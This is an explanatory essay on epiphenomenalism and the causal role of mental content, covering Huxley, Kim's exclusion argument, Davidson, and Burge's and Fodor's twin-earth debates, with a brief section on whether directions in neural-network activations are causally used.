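# Epiphenomenalism and the Causal Role of Mental Content, in Minds and in Neural Networks

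## What it means to say that a mental property causes nothing

Epiphenomenalism is the view that mental phenomena have causes but no effects. According to the older form of the view, the brain produces mental events such as pains, wishes and beliefs, but these events never affect the brain or the body. Most of the present debate is about another form, according to which mental events do cause behaviour, but never because of their mental properties, such as how they feel or what they are about.

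The word "epiphenomenon" comes from nineteenth-century medicine, where it meant a symptom that accompanied a disease without contributing to it. Reference works disagree about who first used it to name a doctrine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* attributes this to William James in 1890, while Encyclopedia.com's *Mental Causation* says that James borrowed only the medical term and that James Ward coined "epiphenomenalism" in 1903. Few philosophers have wanted the view to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "a theory of last resort", and much of the literature consists of attempts to avoid it.

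### A glass of water

A thirsty woman believes that there is water in the glass in front of her, and she drinks. Someone who explains the drinking by the belief could be claiming any of these things:

1. The belief caused the drinking.
2. The belief caused the drinking because it was a belief, and not a hope or a daydream.
3. The belief caused the drinking because it was about water.

Claim 1 is about an event, which happens at a particular place and time. Claims 2 and 3 are about properties, which many things can share, such as being orange. One event has many properties, and some of them may contribute nothing to a given effect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives an example in which Alice sneezes and Bob catches her cold. The sneeze was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus, so the loud noise caused Bob's cold, but its loudness had nothing to do with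 why he got sick.

The belief could be like the sneeze. Suppose the woman's having the belief at that moment simply was some activity in her brain. Brain activity moves arms, so the belief moved her arm, and claim 1 is true. This doesn't yet settle whether claims 2 and 3 are true.

The kind of mental state a person is in, such as belief or hope, may affect what she does even if the state's content does not. A thirsty person who believes that a glass holds water reaches for it, while one who only hopes that it does might just look inside. A philosopher can accept that this reflects a real difference in how the brain operates and still doubt that anything in the brain responds to the belief's being about water rather than another liquid that looks and tastes the same.

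### Huxley's steam whistle

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley denied claim 1. His address *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874) compared the consciousness of animals to the steam whistle of a locomotive, which the engine produces but which has no influence on its machinery. Later in the address, he extended the claim to people. He wrote that the feeling of willing an act is a "symbol" in consciousness of the brain state that causes the act.

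Part of Huxley's evidence was that a frog without the front part of its brain, which he took to be unconscious, still walked, hopped and swam. He also relied on a French doctor's reports about a former sergeant with a brain injury, who sometimes fell into a trance in which pins and electric shocks produced no sign of pain. In that state the man could roll a cigarette or write a letter. Once, while he was writing on a pile of ten sheets, someone pulled the top sheet away after a line or two, and he carried on with the next. By the fifth sheet only his signature was left to write. He then went through the motions of rereading the letter on the nearly blank page, adding corrections where the missing words would have been.

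These cases show at most that complicated behaviour can occur without consciousness, not that consciousness contributes nothing when it is present. Similarly, a car rolling downhill with its engine off does not show that engines never move cars. Huxley conceded that nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious. He also had a more general reason for his view, which was his conviction that physical mechanism accounts for everything the body does. The modern argument that physical causes leave nothing for mental properties to cause descends from that conviction.

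His view can accommodate the objection that actions plainly follow decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) compares a decision to a falling barometer, which regularly comes before a storm but does not cause it. If one brain event produces both the feeling of deciding and the movement of the arm, the feeling will reliably come before the movement but play no part in causing it.

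### Events that cause, properties that do not

Huxley thought conscious events were distinct from the brain events that produce them. Most philosophers now hold instead that each particular mental event is a physical event. Since physical events have effects, so do mental ones, and Huxley's steam-whistle analogy no longer applies. The remaining worry is whether mental events have any of their effects in virtue of their mental properties. C. D. Broad had already stated both versions of epiphenomenalism in 1925. In a sentence that Encyclopedia.com's *Mental Causation* quotes, he wrote that either mental events are not causes at all, or they are causes only in virtue of their physiological characteristics. Following Brian McLaughlin, philosophers call the first view event (or token) epiphenomenalism and the second property (or type) epiphenomenalism.

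A property of a cause is causally relevant to an effect if the cause has that effect in virtue of the property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) gives the example of a square paperweight that falls into soft clay. Its shape accounts for the shape of the dent and its mass for the depth, while its colour accounts for neither. Relevance is always to a particular feature of the effect. Beebee (2017), in *Epiphenomenalism for Functionalists*, describes a man who greets a colleague with an unusually jaunty "hello". She is surprised, and says hello back as she always does. The jauntiness is relevant to her surprise but not to her reply.

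An epiphenomenal property, or idle property, is one that has causes but is not causally relevant to anything. The loudness of Alice's sneeze is not epiphenomenal merely because it plays no part in giving Bob a cold, since it could still wake a baby in the next room. Fred Dretske's example of a soprano is closer to the worry about minds. She sings a word at a high pitch and a glass shatters, but the glass would have shattered even if the word had meant something else, or nothing. Property epiphenomenalism is the view that what a belief means is as causally irrelevant to behaviour as the meaning of the soprano's word is to the shattering of the glass.

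Donald Davidson thought the question was confused. He held that events cause other events however we describe them, and that nothing causes anything "in virtue of" a property. The sneeze example makes this hard to accept, because a doctor who traces Bob's cold to the virus and rules out the noise has learned something about the cold, not just chosen a way to describe it.

Beebee, unusually, accepts the conclusion. She argues that mental properties probably cause nothing, and that this is less alarming than it sounds because mental events still cause behaviour and mental properties remain useful in explaining it.

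### Higher-level and relational properties

Most of the difficulty in explaining how mental properties could cause anything comes from two features of those properties, which are easily confused. The first is that they are higher-level. A thing has a higher-level property because it has more basic properties that realise it, and different basic properties could realise the same higher-level one. For example, a wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though the physical structures that make them easy to break are quite different. Pain seems to be similar, since an octopus in pain may be in a very different neural state from a person in pain.

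The other feature is being relational, which means that a thing has the property partly because of how it is related to other things. A ball of rock is a planet partly because it orbits a star, and on the usual definition an exact duplicate drifting alone through space would not be one. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah is taller than Jack, and she can lose that property without changing at all if Jack grows enough.

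Fragility is a higher-level property but not a relational one. Its definition mentions breaking, but a glass that sits in a cupboard for a century is fragile the whole time because of its own make-up. Being a planet is relational but not mental. So an argument that higher-level properties cause nothing, or that relational ones cause nothing, would also apply to many properties outside psychology.

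Philosophers disagree about whether even fragility is causally relevant to anything. Beebee argues that it is not. When someone takes a sleeping pill and falls asleep, the pill's chemistry is relevant to the sleep, and she argues that counting its power to induce sleep as relevant too counts the same contribution twice. She thinks the same is true of being in pain, if pain is defined by its typical causes and effects. Her argument also implies that being a hallucinogen is causally irrelevant, and readers may reasonably wonder whether a standard that so many ordinary properties fail is the right one.

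Even philosophers who think that mental properties are distinct from physical ones usually accept that they depend on them. This dependence is called supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the colours of its pixels, because the picture cannot change unless some of the pixels do. *Type Physicalism and Causal Exclusion* (2013) sets out Jaegwon Kim's version for minds, which says that, necessarily, if anything has a mental property M at a time, it has at that time some physical property P such that, necessarily, anything that has P has M.

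Whether a property supervenes on a base depends on how much the base includes. Sarah's being taller than Jack supervenes on their two heights together, but not on Sarah's make-up alone. Likewise, a mental property could depend wholly on physical facts, some of them about things outside the brain.

Individuation is what makes a state or event one kind of thing rather than another. A causal power is a thing's capacity to produce effects of a certain kind in given circumstances, such as a key's capacity to open locks of a certain shape. A difference in kind need not bring a difference in causal powers. A footprint is a footprint because a foot made it, so a hollow that rain wore into exactly the same shape is not a footprint. The two hollows differ in kind because of their histories, but water collects in both in the same way, so their causal powers with respect to water are the same.

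### Content, vehicle and feeling

The content of a mental state is what it represents, for instance that there is water in the glass. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. A single vehicle can carry two contents. For example, the printed letters g-i-f-t mean a present to an English reader and poison to a German one. Content-fixing facts are the facts that determine what a state or word represents. For the printed word, these are facts about how English or German speakers use it, not facts about the ink.

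The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Lilian, who thinks of a tree in the quad by going into a certain brain state. On a widely held view, that state represents the tree because of how Lilian is related to the tree, so the same kind of state could represent something else in someone with different surroundings. No one doubts that the brain state can make her say "There is a tree in the quad", but philosophers question whether the fact that it is about a tree helps cause her to say it, since the tree and her dealings with it lie outside her head.

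Content differs from feeling, the other main target of epiphenomenalism. Pains, tastes and afterimages have a felt quality, and some philosophers who think that beliefs make a causal difference doubt that felt qualities do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against assuming that an argument about one carries over to the other. The two are still connected, because if a pain causes the belief that one is in pain, and that belief makes one cry out, then the pain has a physical effect. Anyone who holds that pains have no physical effects must therefore deny one of those steps.

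A well-known objection is that if a speaker's pain has no part in producing the words "I am in terrible pain", then it seems the speaker would say them with or without the pain, and they are worthless as testimony. Epiphenomenalists reply that the same brain event causes both the pain and the words, so the speaker would not say them unless the pain had just occurred. This may preserve the report's value as evidence, but the pain still has no part in causing it.

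Belief is in some ways an easier case than the taste of coffee. It is at least plausible to define a belief by what it does, and nobody has convincingly defined the taste that way. But belief raises a difficulty that the taste does not, because a belief's content, or what it is about, may depend on things far away or long past. Content is the main subject from here on.

### The same question about a neural network

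An artificial neural network is a calculation made up of many small parts called units. In the simplest designs, each unit takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight (a number adjusted during training), adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The result for a particular input is the unit's activation. The units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are inputs to the next. In a network that writes text, the last layer gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word.

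A direction is a fixed weighted combination of activations, which researchers think may carry one piece of information. Suppose three units have activations 2, 1 and 5, and the direction multiplies them by 0.5, −1 and 0.4. The value along the direction is then 1 − 1 + 2 = 2. Real networks have thousands of units in a layer, but the sum works the same way.

Suppose someone finds a direction whose value is high when the network processes cheerful text and low when it processes gloomy text. The activations as a whole affect what the network writes, because the later layers compute the output from them. But the value along this direction is a higher-level property that many different patterns of activation could realise, and the later layers might not use it. A probe, a small model trained to predict the text's mood from the activations, could succeed whether or not the later layers use the value.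 Researchers therefore also intervene by setting the value themselves and checking whether the writing changes.

Suppose that a lower value along the direction makes the next sentence gloomier. Claim 3 about the glass of water still has a counterpart here. The fact that the direction tracks mood is relational, since it depends on the texts that raise and lower its value and on what makes those texts cheerful or gloomy. The later layers receive only numbers, and the same numbers would lead to the same next word even if they had nothing to do with mood.

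## The argument that physical causes leave mental properties no work

Huxley was convinced that physical mechanism accounts for everything a body does. From the late 1980s, Jaegwon Kim developed an argument based on a similar conviction, and most later work on mental causation tries to answer it. He argued against nonreductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical properties but are not identical with them. He claimed that anyone who holds this view must accept that mental properties cause nothing. He found that unacceptable, so he recommended identifying mental properties with physical ones. Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, states the conclusion as a conditional: if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical with physical ones.

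### Kim's exclusion argument

A sufficient cause is one that is enough, in the circumstances, to bring about its effect. Overdetermination occurs when an effect has two separate sufficient causes, as when two bullets hit a man's heart at once and either would have killed him. With these terms, the premises are:

1. Supervenience: mental properties supervene on physical properties.
2. Distinctness: mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
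3. Completeness: every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
4. Exclusion: no effect has more than one sufficient cause, except in cases of overdetermination.
5. No regular overdetermination: the effects of mental causes are not regularly cases of overdetermination.

Bennett (2007) points out in *Exclusion Again* that the argument does not depend on any defect in mental properties themselves. She compares them to qualified applicants for whom "there are no job openings" because physical causes have filled every post.

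Kim's best-known version, which Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, sets out with diagrams, starts with one mental state causing another. Suppose that the thirsty woman's belief that there is water in the glass leads her to form an intention to drink. Let M be the property of having that belief and M* the property of having that intention. Let P and P* be the neural properties on which M and M* supervene. The argument then runs as follows:

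1. Suppose that M causes M*.
2. Anything that has P* must have M*, whatever happened beforehand. So M can bring about M* only by bringing about P*, just as the only way to change a picture on a screen is to change some of its pixels.
3. P* is physical, so by completeness it has a sufficient physical cause, which we can take to be P.
4. M is not identical with P, so P* now appears to have two sufficient causes.
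5. This is not a case of overdetermination, so one of the two is not a cause after all. Completeness requires a physical cause, so M has to go.

It follows that M does not cause P*, and therefore does not cause M* either. If the argument is sound, mental properties contribute nothing to bodily movement or to the steps by which one thought leads to another.

Block accepts that M can cause M* only by causing P*, but he denies that when P* has two sufficient causes, one must be ruled out. Kim liked to say that P does all the causal work, which suggests a fixed amount of work that M and P would have to share. Block replies that if causation rests on causal laws, and such laws exist at several levels, then we cannot add up the work done at different levels and find too much.

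### Completeness and the nervous system

Completeness is an empirical claim, and the usual evidence for it is that physicists have explained a great many physical events without needing a mental cause to fill a gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a similar argument applies to the nervous system, and Robinson (2003) sets it out in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*. Muscles contract because motor neurons release chemicals, which they do when an electrical pulse arrives. The pulse consists of charged atoms moving along the cell and across its membrane, through gates that open only under particular conditions. Robinson thinks that anyone who keeps these details in mind will find it incredible that something could move an arm by bypassing this process.

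Some philosophers reject completeness anyway. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that if it conflicts with explanations that work, such as explaining a trip to the freezer by the pain of a sprained ankle, we should reject completeness and keep the explanations. Robin Hendry finds signs in chemistry that larger structures influence their parts. But rejecting completeness would make room for mental causes only if some events in the brain lacked sufficient physical causes, and neuroscientists have so far had no need to suppose that any do. Kim thought that a pain that could move a limb independently of the physical causes would be something like telekinesis.

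Kim needs the other premises because completeness alone does not exclude mental causes. An event with a sufficient physical cause could also have a mental cause.

### One property or many

Most physicalists accept that mental properties are distinct from physical ones because of multiple realisation. If pain has different neural realisers in people and octopuses, it cannot be identical with both. Kim answered that the word "pain" refers to different properties in different species. Pain-in-humans is identical with one neural property, and pain-in-octopuses is identical with another. Each has all the effects of the neural property it is identical with, so there is no second cause.

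The drawback is that a person and an octopus no longer share the property of being in pain. Two people may not share it either, because their neural states probably differ subtly. A psychologist who finds that animals in pain guard an injured limb would have found a collection of separate regularities with a common name. Kim was willing to accept this, but it removes much of what made psychology look like a general science.

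John Heil and David Robb try to keep both the identity and the generality by distinguishing a type of property from a particular instance of it, such as the redness of this tomato. They say the woman's instance of M is identical to her instance of P, although the mental and physical types are different. Critics reply that one can still ask a version of Kim's question, which is whether the instance has its effects because it belongs to the mental type or the physical one.

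Kim came to think that feelings could not be identified with physical states. He concluded that felt qualities cannot be defined by their causes and effects, and he saw no other way to reduce them. The website Closer to Truth quotes him as saying that physicalism "will not be able to survive intact and in its entirety." His own argument then implies that felt qualities have no physical effects.

### Two assassins

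Kim's examples of overdetermination include two assassins shooting a man dead at the same moment, and a fire started by both faulty wiring and a lightning strike. Such coincidences occur, but Kim found it "at best extremely odd" that every action should have two such causes. Beakley (2002), in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, compares Kim's many statements of the argument and concludes that Kim must be objecting to systematic overdetermination, because he allows the occasional kind.

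Kim also argued that M and P could not both be sufficient causes. If one assassin had not fired, the other would still have killed the man. So if M and P are like the assassins, M would have produced the woman's movement even without P. The movement would then have had no physical cause, which contradicts completeness.

Block replies by supposing that Cain strangled Abel. If both men had eaten different portions of the same kinds of food for the ten years beforehand, their bodies would have consisted mostly of different molecules, and Abel would still have died. So if we imagine that the actual molecular events did not occur, the most natural alternative is that similar ones occurred instead. Likewise, if the woman's brain had not had exactly property P, she might have had the same belief because of a slightly different neural property, which would have moved her arm instead, so her movement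 has a physical cause in either case.

This is why the assassins are a poor model for a property and its realiser. Someone could disarm one assassin without affecting the other, but physicalists hold that P guarantees M, so nobody could remove the belief and leave the neural property in place. Bennett argues that ordinary overdetermination requires two completely distinct causes, and that M and P are not distinct enough to qualify. A physicalist can therefore reject the exclusion principle. Dualists think that only a law of nature, which could have been different, ties feelings to brain states. For them, M and P are like the two assassins, so they cannot reject the principle on the same grounds.

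Sydney Shoemaker proposes that M and P could both be causes because the causal powers of M are some of the causal powers of P. When a man steps on a woman's toe, both he and his foot hurt her, and no one thinks that he didn't hurt her because his foot did. Kim objected that this assumes the disputed claim that M has any causal powers at all. The objection is fair if Shoemaker's proposal is meant as an argument that mental properties have effects. But it does not save the exclusion argument, since Bennett only has to show that the premises give no good reason to deny that mental properties have effects.

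Her reply depends on P guaranteeing M, though. That is a reasonable assumption for a higher-level property that depends only on the state of the brain, but much less so for a belief's being about water, if the same neural state could have been about something else in different surroundings.

Barry Loewer accepts the overdetermination, which he thinks is harmless. Kim replied that human agency needs productive causation, in which the cause generates the effect, and not just an effect that depends on its cause. *Kim's dilemma* challenges the assumption that mental causation is productive. Other critics hold that a cause is whatever makes a difference to its effect, and that mental properties can make a difference even if neurons do all the producing. An epiphenomenalist could accept this use of the word "cause" without feeling that they had conceded anything important.

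### Earthquakes, eyes and cancer

None of the premises depends on anything specific to minds. Many different physical arrangements could make something an earthquake or an eye. So if a property causes nothing whenever its physical realiser is distinct from it, then being an earthquake has never knocked down a building, and being an eye has never helped an animal find food.

Block argues further that if properties at each level lose their effects to properties at the level below, only properties at the lowest level of physics cause anything. He says it is an open scientific question whether there is a lowest level, and if there is none, then on this view nothing would cause anything. He imagines a tobacco company's lawyer arguing on this basis that nobody yet knows whether cancer ever causes death. Since the lawyer is plainly wrong, Block concludes that the exclusion principle is false.

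Kim replied by distinguishing orders from levels. A sleeping pill's power to induce sleep is a second-order property: the property of having some other property that causes sleep. The chemical property that realises it is of a lower order but belongs to the same pill. The pill and its molecules, however, are at different levels. According to Kim, the exclusion argument concerns a second-order property and its realiser, which belong to the same thing, so it gives no reason to think that the causal powers of wholes really belong to their parts. For example, a ten-kilogram rock can dent a car roof because of its mass, which no molecule in the rock has.

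This works for the rock only if Kim adds an identity claim. The version of the argument with M and P* relies on supervenience, not on second-order properties, and the rock's mass supervenes on the masses of its molecules. To preserve the mass's causal role, Kim has to say that having that mass just is having molecules whose masses add up to ten kilograms, which is plausible enough. Being an eye is a harder case. A fly's eye and a human eye do similar jobs with different structures, and these structures belong to the eyes themselves, so by Kim's own distinction they may leave the property of being an eye with no causal work. He could divide that property as he divided pain, into being-an-eye-in-flies and being-an-eye-in-humans, but biologists would then lose the single property that figures in their generalisations about eyes. Kim's reply stops causation from draining away altogether, but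 it does not preserve a causal role for the general properties that most sciences outside physics use.

He also answered that we should ask how higher-level properties could have effects, not whether they do. If so, the argument raises a puzzle about most of science and gives no special reason to doubt that mental properties have effects. Robinson makes a similar point with pumps. One could explain everything a pump does by describing its parts and the particles of the fluid, without mentioning that it is a pump, yet it would be absurd to say that pumps don't move fluids. If the property of believing something has no effects only in the sense that being a pump has none, he thinks materialists have no reason to worry. Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind and language, rejects Kim's argument outright because he has more confidence in successful psychological explanations than in the argument's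 metaphysical premises.

### Davidson's anomalous monism

Before Kim, critics had already raised the charge of idleness against Donald Davidson's theory of mind. In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson defended three claims that seem to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and the reverse.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions.
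3. There are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

He made the third claim because we interpret people by standards of rationality, attributing to them the beliefs and desires that make most sense of them as reasonable people, and nothing in physics corresponds to those standards. He reconciled the claims by concluding that every mental event that causes a physical one is a physical event, which falls under a strict law because of its physical description. He called this position anomalous monism, "monism" because there is only one kind of event and "anomalous" because the mental is not subject to strict laws.

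Suppose Gus decides to turn on the light and flips the switch. On Davidson's theory, his decision caused his finger to move, but the strict law connecting the two events involves only physical properties. Critics inferred that the decision moved his finger in virtue of those properties alone, and that its being a decision had nothing to do with it. Davidson denied that events cause things in virtue of properties at all. His defenders replied more convincingly that properties can be relevant without appearing in a strict law. Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry, there is oxygen and so on, but no one concludes that the striking was irrelevant. Louise Antony objected that Davidson cannot easily use this answer, because his theory seems to leave mental properties with no role in determining which causal regularities hold.

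Neil Campbell accepts part of the critics' conclusion. On his reading of Davidson, reasons are causes, but explaining an action by a reason shows that the action was rational and does not explain it causally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explanatory Epiphenomenalism* replies that one explanation can do both, and that a reason would satisfy us as an explanation only if people with such reasons generally acted on them.

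### Living with the conclusion

Jerry Fodor wrote that if his wanting something is not literally responsible for his reaching for it, then "it's the end of the world". Robinson, by contrast, denies that feelings cause our actions. If you stare at something green and then look at a white wall, you see a pink afterimage. Nothing on the wall is pink, and Robinson finds it hardly intelligible that the pinkness could be a certain ratio of firing rates among neurons. He also accepts that neural events are sufficient causes of everything we do and that our actions are not regularly overdetermined. He therefore reasons much as Kim does, but instead of giving up the distinctness of mental and physical properties, as Kim would, he concludes that felt qualities have no effects.

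One objection to epiphenomenalism is that without mental causes nobody acts, and so nobody is responsible for anything. Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, argues in *Rejecting Epiphobia* that this applies only to the extreme view that mental events cause nothing. In his example, Hilda burns her hand on a stove, thinks about it and decides to run cold water over the burn. Her pain and her decision can cause her action even if the painfulness of the pain plays no part. Similarly, he thinks that beliefs whose contents have no causal role still cause actions, and that this is enough for agency.

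Baysan admits that this conflicts with the standard causal theory of action, according to which a person acts for a reason when her beliefs and desires cause the action partly because of their content. His epiphenomenalist has to reject that theory, which seems a larger concession than he suggests. If the fact that the woman's belief was about water did nothing to make her drink, it is hard to see in what sense she drank for the reason that there was water in the glass.

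The objection from self-knowledge is that reports of pain may not express knowledge even if a common cause in the brain makes them reliable. Many philosophers think that people can know something only if it has affected them, as a tree affects someone who sees it. Robinson denies this for experience. If the pain did act on the brain, it would cause one neural event, which would cause another, and so on until the person spoke, and nothing in the later events would reveal whether the pain had been one of the causes. He argues that the person's words express knowledge because they are reliably connected with the pain, and that a common cause can provide this connection just as well.

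He adds that perception is the wrong model for how we know our experiences. A tree looks a certain way, but its look does not itself look some way. If we needed a further inner state to detect each experience, we might need another to detect that one, and so on. David Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion by holding that an experience is part of the belief about it and so need not cause that belief. Baysan notes that the epiphenomenalist needs some such account. The view is paradoxical if felt qualities are by definition things with which we are directly acquainted and acquaintance requires causation.

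These replies do more to show that reports of experience are accurate than to explain why anyone makes them. On Robinson's theory, all the causes of his writing about pink afterimages were neural, and the same causes in a creature with no experiences would have produced the same essay. He can answer that the actual laws connecting brains and experiences do not allow such a creature. Michael Pauen asks how an epiphenomenalist could have evidence for those laws, since that evidence would have to come partly from memories of past experiences, and on this theory those experiences had no effect on memory. Alexander Staudacher compares this to demanding proof that one is not a brain in a vat, which no one expects physicists to provide before they do physics. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because Pauen's doubt arises from epiphenomenalists' own claims about experience, whereas the brain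 in a vat is a problem for everybody.

The remaining objection is that natural selection can favour a trait only if the trait affects what happens to the organism, so it could not have favoured feelings that do nothing. Epiphenomenalists can reply that selection favoured certain neural processes and feelings came with them, much as the redness of blood came with haemoglobin, which carries oxygen. William James's version of the objection is harder to answer. Eating when hungry is generally pleasant and being burned is generally unpleasant. If feelings had no effects, creatures that enjoyed being burned would have survived just as well, provided they still pulled away, and the match between pleasure and benefit would be an extraordinary coincidence.

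The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* describes a reply that Robinson has developed. Some neural processes make an animal repeat or continue whatever led to them, and "pleasure" is the name for whatever these reward processes produce in consciousness. Selection would favour animals whose reward processes respond to useful things, so pleasure would go with useful things. This explains why we call the feeling that accompanies reward "pleasure". It less clearly explains why that feeling is pleasant, unless being pleasant is nothing more than being what reward processes produce, and James would hardly have accepted that.

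## The argument that content cannot be a cause because it depends on the environment

Many philosophers think that an exact duplicate of a person's brain could have beliefs with different contents in other surroundings. Tyler Burge has defended this view since 1979, partly building on Hilary Putnam's work on the meanings of words. If the view is right, Bennett's reply to the exclusion argument does not protect content. The view also leads to another argument that content has no effects, and this one does not depend on the exclusion argument.

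### Aluminium and twalum

Burge uses the example of aluminium. Suppose that Nora has cooked in aluminium pans and wrapped sandwiches in aluminium foil. She knows that aluminium is a light, silvery metal but knows nothing about its chemistry. She can still have thoughts about aluminium, such as that it is light.

Imagine a planet with no aluminium. Its pans and foil are made of another metal, twalum, which nobody could tell from aluminium without laboratory tests. The people there call it "aluminium". One of them is Twin Nora, who matches Nora particle for particle and always has. Neither she nor anyone she has learned from has ever come across aluminium or had a theory about it. So when she says "Aluminium is light", she is thinking about twalum, and her thought differs from Nora's even though the two women are physically the same.

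Burge calls this conclusion anti-individualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* defines it as the view that the natures of most mental states that represent something depend partly on matters beyond the individual who has them. Individualists hold that physical duplicates must have the same thoughts. Burge's argument relies on the fact that people can think about things without knowing everything about them. If only chemists could think about aluminium, Nora would never have had the thought.

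Most discussions use Putnam's example, in which the other planet has a liquid, called "twater" or "XYZ", that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. Human brains are largely water, so the twins in that example could not be duplicates. Philosophers usually ignore this problem, which the aluminium case avoids.

The relevant surroundings can also be social. In Burge's best-known case, a man with arthritis in his ankles tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis is by definition a disease of the joints. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community where people use "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There his statement would be true, so it must express a different belief. The two communities have the same diseases and differ only in how people use the word.

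According to the encyclopedia, few philosophers now deny anti-individualism, but *Why Broad Content Can't Influence Behaviour* (Gaukroger 2016) lists several recent defences of individualism.

### Why the twins make content look idle

Suppose that Nora and Twin Nora each want to wrap a sandwich. The same patterns of light reach their eyes, their brains go through the same changes, and the same signals reach the same muscles. The argument that content is idle then runs as follows:

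1. A person's surroundings and history affect how her body moves only by affecting what is inside it.
2. The twins are the same inside.
3. So, in the same circumstances, their bodies move in the same way.
4. Their thoughts have different contents.
5. So the difference in content makes no difference to how their bodies move.

Someone who makes this argument can accept that aluminium affects Nora, since light from the foil reaches her eyes. But twalum reflects light in the same way and would have affected her just as much. Fred Dretske raised a related worry about facts in a person's past. Burge also uses the twins to argue that mental events are not physical events, but the worry about content arises whether or not he is right.

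One objection is that the twins do behave differently, because Nora picks up aluminium and Twin Nora picks up twalum. Gaukroger replies that we should compare them in the same place. If someone secretly swapped the two women overnight, Nora would pick up twalum and Twin Nora would pick up aluminium. What each picks up depends on where she is, not on what her thoughts are about. Similarly, a toaster has the power to make toast even when it is unplugged, so to compare what two toasters can do, we would need to plug in both.

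### Fodor's coin

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor used the twins to argue about how a scientific psychology should classify mental states. Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, examines his two main premises:

1. Sciences classify things by their causal powers, and two things have the same causal powers if and only if they would have the same effects in all circumstances that the laws of nature allow.
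2. Causal powers supervene on local microstructure, which for mental states means the structure of the brain.

Since the twins have the same brain structure, their thoughts have the same causal powers. Fodor concluded that a scientific psychology should classify their thoughts together, even if everyday psychology does not.

Fodor illustrated this with a dime. He called every particle in the universe an H-particle when the dime was heads up and a T-particle when it was tails up, so he could change every particle from one to the other by turning the dime over. He wrote that a physics using these categories would be "mad", because being an H-particle makes no difference to what a particle can do. He thought it was just as misguided for psychologists to classify the twins' thoughts by the chemistry of their surroundings.

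Fodor gave two replies to the objection that the twins' thoughts do have different effects, since one twin asks for water and the other for twater. He said first that if this were a difference in causal powers, the twins' brain states would have different causal powers too, and neurologists would have to classify physically identical brains differently. He also pointed out that a believer in H-particles could likewise say that H-particles cause "H-interactions" while T-particles cause "T-interactions".

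Egan answers the point about brains with the example of two physically identical answering machines that produce the same sounds. One belongs to a single person, and callers hear "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel, and callers hear "Isle of View. Please leave a message." A linguist would say that these are different messages, but nobody would infer that the machines have different causal powers. Likewise, the twins could make different requests without any difference in their brains.

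As Egan points out, this doesn't help anyone who wants to show that content is causally relevant. If the machines can produce different messages while having the same causal powers, the twins' thoughts could produce different requests while having the same causal powers. She also thinks Fodor misdescribes what is wrong with H-particles. In her view, the category is useless because physicists could explain nothing new with it, not because it is relational. Whether content is equally useless depends on what psychologists can explain with it, and no general principle about science can settle that.

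Fodor also suspected his opponents of believing in a kind of action at a distance, in which the metal on a planet alters people's minds without altering their bodies. Burge replied, in a 1986 paper that Egan quotes, that "Causation is local", but that the kind of mental state a person is in can still depend on the person's surroundings. Similarly, whether Sarah is taller than Jack depends partly on his height, though nothing passes from him to her. This kind of dependence doesn't require action at a distance. But being taller than Jack may have no effect on what Sarah does, and the content of her mental states could also have no effect.

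### What planets have and water thoughts lack

Fodor accepted that relational properties can matter to science. Being a planet, for example, affects what a rock does, because a planet follows a certain path around its star and that path determines what it can bump into. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, finds that three of Fodor's claims cannot all be true: causal powers supervene on local microstructure, being a planet is a causal power, and two rocks with the same microstructure can differ in whether they are planets.

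In a 1991 paper, "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content", Fodor tried to say which relational properties count as causal powers. Suppose one cause has the property CP1 and its effect has EP1, while another cause has CP2 and its effect has EP2. Suppose also that the difference between the causes is responsible for the difference between the effects, meaning that if the first cause had had CP2 instead, its effect would have had EP2 instead of EP1, and vice versa. Fodor held that this responsibility makes the difference between CP1 and CP2 a difference in causal power only if it is not a conceptual truth that when one cause has CP1 and another has CP2, their effects have EP1 and EP2 respectively.

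A conceptual truth is one that follows from the meanings of the words, such as that bachelors are unmarried. Anyone with a sibling has the "power" to have sons who are nephews, but this follows from what "nephew" means. Fodor added that a property could be a causal power with respect to one effect but not another. If a disease gave a rash to everyone with a sibling, then having a sibling would be a causal power with respect to rashes.

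Planets meet the condition if the effect we choose is moving in an ellipse, which is not part of the definition of a planet and which astronomers had to discover. Going around a star would not qualify, because that is part of what it is to be a planet.

H-particles fail the test. They take part in H-interactions only because "H-interaction" is defined as an interaction between H-particles, and there is no reason to think that the position of Fodor's dime affects distant particles in any other way.

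Fodor argued that water thoughts fail in the same way. Suppose a man is drilling for water while his twin is drilling for twater. Their actions differ in this way because their thoughts differ. But the man's drilling counts as drilling for water, and not for twater, only because it comes from thoughts about water. It is therefore a conceptual truth that thoughts about water lead to drilling for water and thoughts about twater lead to drilling for twater.

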